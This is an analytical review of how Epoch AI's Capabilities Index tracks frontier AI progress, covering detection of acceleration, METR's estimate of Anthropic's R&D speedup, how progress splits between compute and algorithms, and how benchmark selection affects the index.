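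The trend line is fitted to record-setting models, so it might not change even if progress stopped completely, because the analysis would gain no new data. In its April report, Epoch AI also tried carrying the best score forward day by day, which shows a stall as a flat stretch. It reached the same broad conclusions with both methods.

Such a pause can mislead, as in the summer of 2026. When Epoch AI took its data on September 1, Fable 5 had held the record for 12 weeks, and the trend line had moved 2.7 points above it. The closest challenger, Claude Opus 5, had scored 161.6. Those weeks alone gave some reason to suspect a slowdown, but the next records were well above 162.5.

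Ho and colleagues used simulations to measure how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. They generated artificial models whose true capability rose by 0.55 units a year until a known date and faster after it, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, added noise to the scores, and kept only those that weren't close to 0% or 100%. They then fitted the stitched scale to these scores, drew two line segments through the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second segment was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

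With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

But the method raised false alarms in 38% of simulations in which the pace never changed. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one in five cases involved a real doubling and the method always caught it, 100 cases would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so about 60% of alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

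On the real data, the ratio was 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the break in 2024. Ho and colleagues add on Epoch AI's website that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single sharp break in their simulations.

The simulations didn't include slowdowns, which are probably harder to detect. After three months, doubling the pace from 0.55 units a year would put the frontier 0.14 units above the old trend, while halving it would put the frontier only 0.07 units below. With the same noise, the smaller gap would take longer to stand out. Slower progress may also produce fewer record scores, and so fewer points for estimating the new slope.

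A slowdown that began in the autumn of 2026 could therefore still be undetectable. If the pace had halved in mid-2025, however, the slowdown should be visible by now, because the frontier would have gained only about 7 points in the year after GPT-5. It had gained 12.5 by the following June.

### The record in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line, extended to that date, gives 167.9, with a band from 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 was about six points above the line, at a level the trend wouldn't reach until April 2027.

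Fable 5.2's score is right at the upper edge of the band. Epoch AI reports it as a whole number, so the unrounded value could be inside or outside. Epoch AI had also just refitted the index with its Bayesian model, whereas the trend line and the band come from the old version. The refit moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, and lowering Fable 5.2's score by one point would put it inside the band.

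Even if the old trend still held, one frontier model in 20 should land above the band's upper edge by chance. The band also describes the next model to set a record, and GPT-6 Astra set one before Fable 5.2 did. Checking more new records makes it more likely that at least one will look exceptional. Epoch AI calls the result notable but "just one data point".

Records also tend to overstate progress slightly, because a model is more likely to take first place if measurement errors favour it. Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra above Claude Opus 5.5 but put the chance that this order was right at 72%. The bias affects old records as well as new ones, so it distorts the level of the frontier more than its slope.

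Fable 5.2 is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up again, but stronger evidence against a slowdown. If the frontier had advanced at half its former pace after June, it would have reached about 165 by November.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic, which set the record, also tracks progress on AECI, its internal version of the index, whose scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic looks for an acceleration by fitting two straight segments to its scores over time. It divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio, which measures how much progress has sped up.

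In its account of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described a line fitted to eight of its frontier models, ending with Opus 4.6, that rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only one point above the line. Because it scored below Mythos Preview, it wasn't a frontier model and didn't count towards the slope ratio.

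The post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives reasons for caution about the Mythos jump. Leaked information suggested Mythos belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If the jump came from an unusually large training run, progress could return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would raise their scores on AECI relative to the public index.

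METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment from the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4.

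METR suggests that 1.9 and 1.4 may differ because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Epoch AI's public scores show a similar difference. The table gives the average gain per year from the best model at the start of each period to the best model at the end. The first period runs from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to the best model available in early October 2025, and the second runs from that model to Fable 5.2.

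| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 12.9 | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| Best model from any developer | 14.8 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

The public scores suggest why Anthropic's ratio is higher. In early October 2025, its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than three points behind GPT-5 Pro. Anthropic had to close that gap as well as keep up with the frontier, so its rate rose by more than the frontier's.

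These figures depend heavily on Fable 5.2. If the second period ends with Fable 5 in June 2026, the ratios fall to 1.7 and 1.2. Starting the second period from GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 Pro, which was hardly better, would also cut the frontier's rate from 21.8 to 19.1 points a year. The table also mixes the old and new versions of the index, since only Fable 5.2's score comes from the Bayesian fit.

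METR based its overall estimate on more than the index. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it's unclear how well the result applies to more complex real-world work.

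Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

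According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That judgement concerns the pace of research at one company, not the return to each tenfold increase in training compute.

METR has since examined publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

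## How much of the yearly rise is due to compute?

In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models gained about 13 points a year while developers used increasing amounts of compute to train them. Suppose that training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 each year, or about 0.65 of an order of magnitude. If compute alone had produced the gains, each tenfold increase would have added about 20 points. Within the Llama families, a tenfold increase added only about 9. Better training methods and better data probably explain most of the difference, since they raise capability even when compute stays the same. Analysts therefore can't infer much about returns to compute from a steep yearly trend unless they first separate these causes.

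### Splitting the trend in two

Ho and colleagues do this with the logarithmic law, C = k log F + b, using natural logarithms and the slope k from the Llama families. The constant b measures the quality of the training recipe, including algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues subtract k log F from each model's capability to find its b, then measure how quickly b rises from one frontier model to the next.

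With k at 0.168, b rose by 0.297 units a year. A developer who never increased its training compute would still have gained about 0.3 units a year, or 7 ECI points, by keeping up with the best recipes. Getting the same gain from compute alone would have taken

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

times as much of it. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, developers could match it a year later with about 1.7 × 10²⁴.

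The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 units, or 46% of the rise, for compute. To add that much, compute must have grown by a factor of exp(0.253 / 0.168), or about 4.5, each year.

That is close to other figures for compute growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1 times a year for notable models. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland uses 4.5 times a year and guesses that software accounts for 55% of progress, almost the same split as Ho and colleagues'.

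But the agreement on compute growth is weak evidence for the split, because the calculation is nearly circular. Ho and colleagues get b by subtracting k log F from capability, so subtracting the rise in b from the rise in capability mostly recovers the compute growth already in their data, whatever the value of k. When they estimate k from all models instead of from families, they get 0.22, and b rises by 0.21 units a year. The implied growth in compute is then 4.7 times a year, which also looks reasonable, but compute's share of the rise is about 60% instead of 46%.

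### Why a small k inflates the estimate

The next table varies only k, keeping the yearly rise at 0.55 units and compute growth at 4.5 times a year. The last column gives Ho and colleagues' published estimates.

| Source of k | k | Units from compute | Units from methods | Compute's share | Yearly fall in compute needed | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 60% | 2.7× | 2.7× |
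| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% | 3.5× | 4× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 49% | 4.7× | 5× |
| Family average | 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 46% | 5.9× | 6× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 33% | 22× | 20× |

A small slope k raises the estimate of algorithmic progress in two ways. Less of the yearly rise is attributed to compute, which leaves more for methods, and each unit of capability corresponds to more compute. To gain 0.3 units, a developer would need 4.5 times more compute with Llama 2's slope, but 12 times more with Llama 3.1's. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in k produces a large error in the estimated compute saving.

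When Ho and colleagues also allow for statistical error, their range runs from 1 to 50 times a year. The lower end comes from Llama 2 and means no reduction in compute. The upper end comes from Llama 3.1, the model family whose slope they trust least. If Meta's largest model helped to train the smaller ones, that slope is too shallow and the 20-fold estimate is too high.

Compute's share of the yearly rise is less sensitive to k, ranging from a third to three-fifths in the table. All these figures assume that a slope measured on Meta's models also applies to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

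### Why other estimates differ

Estimates of the yearly saving range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold, partly because researchers are measuring different things.

A widely quoted estimate of a threefold yearly saving in compute comes from a 2024 study that Anson Ho also led. It measured how well hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so it covers only pretraining. With k at 0.168, a threefold saving adds 0.18 units a year. Adding the 0.25 units from compute gives 0.44, about a fifth less than the observed 0.55. Improvements in later stages of training could account for the rest.

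*The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, examines the cost of running models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. After adjusting for both, the researchers estimated that better algorithms account for a gain of about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That matches the 2024 study, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

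The sixtyfold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in which Aaron Scher studies how quickly developers match a capability that someone else has already reached. For each of 13 levels on Artificial Analysis's index, Scher finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fits a line through them. The median saving across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives nearly 60-fold. Without one level, where the saving is 30,000-fold a year, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. Scher's guess for the coming year is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

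Catching up is easier than leading because a developer that follows knows the result is possible and can distil the leading model, which adds little to its own compute total. The first model to reach a level may also have used compute wastefully, which would make its successors look especially efficient. A catch-up rate is useful for predicting how soon smaller developers will have today's best capabilities, but it shouldn't go into a decomposition of the frontier trend. With k at 0.168, a sixtyfold yearly reduction in compute would add 0.69 units a year, more than the frontier's entire rise.

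Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison of individual models and found compute savings from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider this method less reliable than their main one. If GPT-5's fivefold saving over the month-old Grok 4 were repeated every month, the yearly saving would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

They also fitted compute and release date together in one regression, which gave 20-fold a year. But compute tends to grow as methods improve, so a regression can't easily separate their effects on capability.

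In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviews these estimates and guesses that the true rate is around tenfold a year once later training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One problem is that the statistical models assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho cites a critic who argues that correcting this could make the rate in the 2024 study up to nine times slower.

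### Gains that depend on scale

The decomposition assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared the LSTM, the leading design for language models in the mid-2010s, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

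Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be 20-fold.

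The study extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to budgets about 100,000 times larger. It also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

If methods and compute strengthen each other, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. Suppose an old recipe gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and a new one gains 12, and that they perform equally well at 10²² FLOP. A developer who moves from the old recipe at 10²³ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁵ gains 26 points. If we count the extra compute first, it adds 20 points and the new recipe adds 6. If we count the recipe first, it adds 2 points and compute adds 24. The 4-point difference between the two counts is the part of the gain that requires both the new recipe and the extra compute.

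The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. As developers train with more compute, the models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, so the rate of progress measured against Transformers is zero.

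Measuring over shorter periods reduces the problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company triples its training compute in a year. The company's new methods reduce the compute needed by about 3.3-fold at the larger scale and 2.5-fold at the previous year's scale. That difference is much smaller than in a comparison that spans a decade.

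Retraining old recipes gives a more direct measurement, though only at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public training datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Over the whole period, changing the data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and changing the design reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han suggest their estimate is low partly because some improvements matter only in larger models. They also judged performance on fairly easy tests, and different data would have done better on other tests.

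### Effective compute and circularity

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on each order of magnitude of effective compute producing a similar gain. The stitched scale can't test that assumption if the analyst also uses the scale to calculate effective compute, because the assumption would then pass whatever the data showed.

Let b₀ be the quality of a reference recipe. A model with quality b performs as well as one with the reference recipe and exp((b − b₀)/k) times as much compute. Its effective compute, E, is its training compute multiplied by that factor:

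E = F × exp((b − b₀)/k), so k log E = k log F + b − b₀

C = k log F + b, so C = k log E + b₀

The last equation is a straight line with slope k. It holds for any set of capability scores, because b is defined as whatever makes the law fit. In the next table, each new model uses ten times as much training compute as the one before it, and the analyst assumes k is 8 points per tenfold increase.

| Step | Growth in training compute | Gain in capability | Inferred growth in effective compute | Gain per tenfold increase in effective compute |
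|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10× | 12 | 32× | 8 |
| Second | 10× | 8 | 10× | 8 |
| Third | 10× | 4 | 3.2× | 8 |

Capability gains shrink by two-thirds, but the last column doesn't change. The analyst has attributed the whole slowdown to methods, which appear to be getting worse by the third step, but the cause could instead be that compute has become less useful.

Ho and colleagues use the law to estimate algorithmic progress, which is not circular, and they warn that capability may not rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. But someone who uses their estimate to argue that returns to effective compute are constant is reasoning in a circle.

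A real test needs a measure of algorithmic progress that doesn't come from the index. A developer could train last year's recipe at several sizes and record how its loss on a fixed set of text falls with compute. It could then calculate how much compute the old recipe would need to match a new model's loss. If the old recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOP and the new model used 3 × 10²⁵, the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. The developer would multiply each model's training compute by its factor and plot index scores against the result. Because the factors are calculated without the index scores, the plot could turn out to be curved rather than straight.

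The developer could also compare recipes by their index scores, but only if it trained the old recipe at the larger scale. Extending the old recipe's curve in a straight line instead would assume what the test is supposed to check.

Some of the necessary data now exist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He published results for 13 OpenAI models, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

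This is an independent sign that pretraining has sped up, but it doesn't separate compute from methods. On LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined two years of research with several increases in compute. If so, part of the sudden improvement was a delayed return to compute. Testing this would require each model's training compute and results from old training recipes run at larger scales.

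A factor based on loss would also leave out any improvement made after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity before post-training, ECI scores still rise 52% as fast as they do at the open frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). About half of recent progress in these models therefore seems to come from outside pretraining.

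### Compute missing from the axis

Charts of capability against training compute often leave out compute for reinforcement learning, because developers rarely publish it. They also leave out inference compute, which models use to answer questions and which is much higher for reasoning models. If both have grown faster than the compute on the chart, newer models appear too far to the left. A line through models from different years is then too steep and overstates the return to each tenfold increase in compute. It could also hide falling returns to pretraining.

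The same omission affects Ho and colleagues' decomposition. They fix k using models from before the reasoning era, so the decomposition attributes any gain from unrecorded compute to better methods. It therefore overstates the pace of algorithmic progress and understates compute's share of the yearly rise.

GPT-5 is an extreme case. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into later training of a smaller model. Yet GPT-5, released less than six months after GPT-4.5, scored 0.56 units higher. The decomposition would attribute the whole gain to better methods, implying that they cut the compute needed for a given score at least 28-fold in that time.

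Adding reinforcement learning to total training compute wouldn't fully solve the problem. A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning compute had nearly caught up with pretraining compute for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If the two were equal, counting both would only double the total. At the Llama slope, a doubling corresponds to 0.12 units, or about 3 ECI points. Reinforcement learning seems to give much larger gains than that for the compute it uses, at least at first, so it needs its own axis and slope.

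The omission may also explain some of the recent acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. Compute for that training could grow very quickly at first because it started from a low base. Once it is as large as pretraining compute, it can't grow faster than a developer's total budget for long, so part of the speedup may disappear.

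## Does the choice of benchmarks decide the result?

A model's index score depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes and on the assumption that one number can describe a model. Estimates of the frontier's pace and of the return to compute use the score as if it were a direct measurement. If the benchmark selection or the assumption is flawed, the index could climb steadily while returns diminish, or level off even though returns aren't diminishing.

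### One number for many skills

If one number is enough, the formula should reproduce models' actual scores from their capability estimates. Ho and colleagues checked this with R², the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical error would be about 11 points at an R² of 0.71 and about 9 at 0.81.

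These results look somewhat better than they should, because the predictions come from a model fitted to the same scores. Benchmarks also agree more when the models being tested differ widely in ability. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank similarly on almost any test, so benchmarks with results from many years look more alike than they are.

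Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, the predicted score was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

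Greg Burnham looked for such patterns more systematically in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums that capture what is left. The first component accounted for about half the variation. All the weights he lists for it are positive, so it works as a measure of general capability, much like the ECI.

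The second component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at office and computer-use tasks but weak at video questions and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Burnham filled gaps in the data with estimates based on similar cases, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

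Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because one underlying ability drives them all, or because developers work on many unrelated skills at once to satisfy their customers. Burnham calls these possibilities "deep" and "contingent", and points out that benchmark scores would look about the same either way. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

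If skills are mostly unrelated, the index rises partly because developers spend more and more on specialised training data for each skill. A steady gain per tenfold increase in compute would then last only as long as developers kept paying for that data.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also finds a strong general ability alongside narrower ones. The researchers analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks, and compared several explanations for the correlations between answers. On a standard measure of misfit, treating the six benchmarks as unrelated scored 0.09, a single general ability scored 0.06, and a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark scored 0.05.

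The study also offers some support for measuring returns to scale with a fitted measure of general ability instead of raw scores. Hardy and colleagues estimated how much performance rises with the logarithm of model size, and how consistent that slope is across benchmarks, model designs, contributors and tuning methods. With raw scores, the slope's reliability was only 0.53 out of 1. By their definition, this means the slope typically varies between settings by about 94% of its average value, so in some settings extra size would hardly help. With the fitted measure, the reliability was 0.97. This result may not carry over to frontier models, because many of the models studied are modified copies of the same few originals, and size is only one part of training compute.

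Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which cover capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. Two benchmarks for the same capability often ranked models no more similarly than two benchmarks for different capabilities. This is consistent with a single general ability behind the scores, but some of the agreement may come from shared test design. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple-choice questions with automatic scoring, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same capability.

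A shared answer format could distort the trend. When models learn to answer in the required form, their scores rise on many tests at once, and the index counts this as general capability. These gains stop once the models have learned the format. This would exaggerate early progress and make later progress look slower, which could be mistaken for diminishing returns.

The number of abilities that researchers find also depends on what they test. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study found three abilities in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another from the same year found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are too narrow.

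Ho and colleagues accept that capability isn't really a single number. They chose the simplest model to see whether it would give informative results, and they invite others to build versions with more dimensions. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says that a highly specialised AI model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

Specialisation mostly adds noise to the frontier trend, because the record passes between developers with different strengths. It biases the trend if the whole industry changes direction. For example, if developers shifted effort from mathematics to skills that few benchmarks cover, the index would flatten even though their models were improving as quickly as before.

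### Following each skill separately

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but we can't use them to tell whether progress has slowed in some skills and not others. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method forces every domain to rise at the same long-run pace as the general index.

To calculate a model's score on the mathematics index, Epoch AI takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI and re-estimates only the model's capability, using its mathematics scores. Suppose that in one year general capability rises by 10 points, while the logits of models' scores rise by 4 on mathematics tests and by 1 on coding tests. The general fit would give the mathematics tests a slope of about 0.4 and the coding tests about 0.1. Dividing each rise by its slope gives 10 points for both subjects, which removes the difference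 in pace.

The domain indices can still show which models are unusually good at something. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than on the general index. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored within a point of their general scores there.

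These differences can decide which model ranks first. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to the summaries on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the general index but 167 in software engineering. An index that weighted software engineering heavily enough would have kept Fable 5.1 ahead. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

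Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison provides better evidence on separate trends. Progress sped up on the mathematics index but not on the WeirdML index, so the doubling of pace on the general index doesn't hold for every skill.

The version of the index with four abilities can also give each ability its own trend. The four roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single-ability version. Its creators see no sign of a slowdown on the first three abilities, and possibly an acceleration on the long practical tasks. No frontier model has been scored on the tests that mainly define the fourth.

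That is weak evidence against diminishing returns, because the method already assumes some progress. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated fits gave different ability estimates. The creators therefore assumed that each new release in a model family would beat the one before it, and by more when the gap between releases was longer. Strong data can override this assumption, but where scores are scarce, it could hide a slowdown.

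### How much each benchmark counts

Every benchmark enters the fit under the same formula, but they don't all have the same influence. A score says more about capability if it rises quickly as models improve and varies little for other reasons. Under the noise formula in the Bayesian version of the index, the information that one score provides about capability is

α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ_b²)

where α is the benchmark's slope, μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score near 50% counts about seven times as much as a WeirdML score near 50%, because the ratio of their slopes is 0.21/0.08, and its square is 6.9.

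Epoch AI says the index deliberately gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. That makes sense for measuring what benchmarks have in common, but it can hide a lack of progress. If stronger models do no better on a test than weaker ones, the fit gives that test a slope near zero, and its scores hardly affect any model's estimated capability. A skill that never improved with larger training runs would barely slow the index's rise, even if people cared about it a lot.

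How benchmarks are grouped also affects the result, because splitting one into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. A hypothetical index has one mathematics test and one coding test, which are equally informative and have fixed difficulties and slopes. The best models gain 14 points a year on both, until their gains in coding fall to 4. The index then slows from 14 points a year to 9. If its makers had split the mathematics test in two, it would slow only to 10.7, and if they had split the coding test instead, to 7.3.

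Splitting a benchmark into several makes no difference when all skills improve at the same rate. When they don't, the index hides diminishing returns if the extra weight falls on fast-improving skills and exaggerates them if it falls on slow ones. The data behind the ECI include some closely related benchmarks. FrontierMath's main set and its Tier 4 count separately, and OSWorld and OSUniverse both test whether models can operate a computer. But leaving out one of two related tests would lose information if they differ in difficulty. Fitting the index to individual questions, as Ho and colleagues suggest, would solve the splitting problem wherever question-level data exist.

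### Who chooses the tests

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also adds older benchmarks, using scores from developers' reports. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general cover only part of economically useful work.

Choosing unsaturated tests creates a subtler problem. Burnham suspects that a new benchmark attracts attention when the best models do badly on it, and its creators may select questions that those models get wrong. Those models then look weaker on the new test than they would on a typical test of the same skill. Later models don't have this disadvantage, so progress looks greater than it is. If this happens with each new wave of tests, the index could keep rising while true gains shrink.

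Researchers could look for this bias by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, but developers have had time to train for those tests. If this training intensifies over time, it too will hide diminishing returns. If it stays the same from one generation to the next, it raises the level of the index without changing its slope.

Developers also choose which results to publish. To counter this, Epoch AI runs many benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish a model's scores whether or not they are good. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the index still uses developers' own figures for some tests.

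A dispute over the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap in scores" for the model on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can build working attacks, into an index that puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and clearly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Substack post *How good is Mythos?* uses a different selection of cybersecurity tests and puts Mythos Preview at most a few weeks ahead of the trend and practically level with GPT-5.5. The two analyses also use different methods, so the choice of tests may not explain the whole gap.

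The general index should be less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, because it combines many more of them from several fields. Anthropic's internal index is a partial check on Epoch AI's selection, since most of its benchmarks are Anthropic's own. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the scores of Anthropic's frontier models also rose steadily on that index before Mythos Preview, which makes it less likely that Epoch AI's selection alone produced the trend.

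After a reader questioned the selection, Epoch AI added an option on its website for users to choose their own benchmarks. However, an index built with the domain method would take its long-run pace from the general index, so it couldn't show whether a different selection changes the long-run trend. To test that, an analyst would have to remove some benchmarks and refit the whole model, including the difficulties and slopes of the remaining benchmarks. Outsiders can do this because Ho and colleagues published their code.

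Even a full refit would be limited by how far back the data go. Epoch AI initially left out most models from before 2023 because their scores were so sparse that the estimates could be misleading. An index that starts in 2023 can't show whether returns to compute fell between the 2019 and 2023 models.

### Where the index loses precision

When scores are near 0% or 100%, noise can easily cover large differences in capability. To estimate the error in a capability estimate from one benchmark, divide the typical noise in a score by the number of percentage points that the score rises for each extra point of capability. With the Bayesian noise formula, this gives

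error in capability ≈ 2σ_b / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

A chart of this error against capability is called a sensitivity curve. The next table gives some values for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, assuming scores on both have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points at an expected score of 50%.

| True capability | Error from ARC-AGI alone | Error from WeirdML alone |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 145 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
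| 160 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 170 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 180 | 18 | 5.3 |

ARC-AGI gives a smaller error than WeirdML for models near 145, but a larger one above about 165. At 180, an ARC-AGI score is almost useless, because models at 170 and 190 would both score above 99%.

The benchmarks that most affect a model's score therefore change as models improve, even if nobody adds or removes a test. A score near 145 depends mainly on steep benchmarks of about that difficulty, while a score near 175 depends on shallower benchmarks and the few that are much harder. If the hardest tests are mostly in mathematics, for instance, the frontier trend will increasingly reflect progress in mathematics. This could hide a slowdown in other skills, or make a stall in mathematics look like a general slowdown.

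Epoch AI includes benchmarks of widely varying difficulty to make its estimates more precise, but it always has few at the hardest end. Anthropic has the same problem. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reports that the company stresses how sensitive its index result for Mythos Preview is to the choice of benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks it would want to use are saturated, which leaves few data points and makes the estimate less certain.

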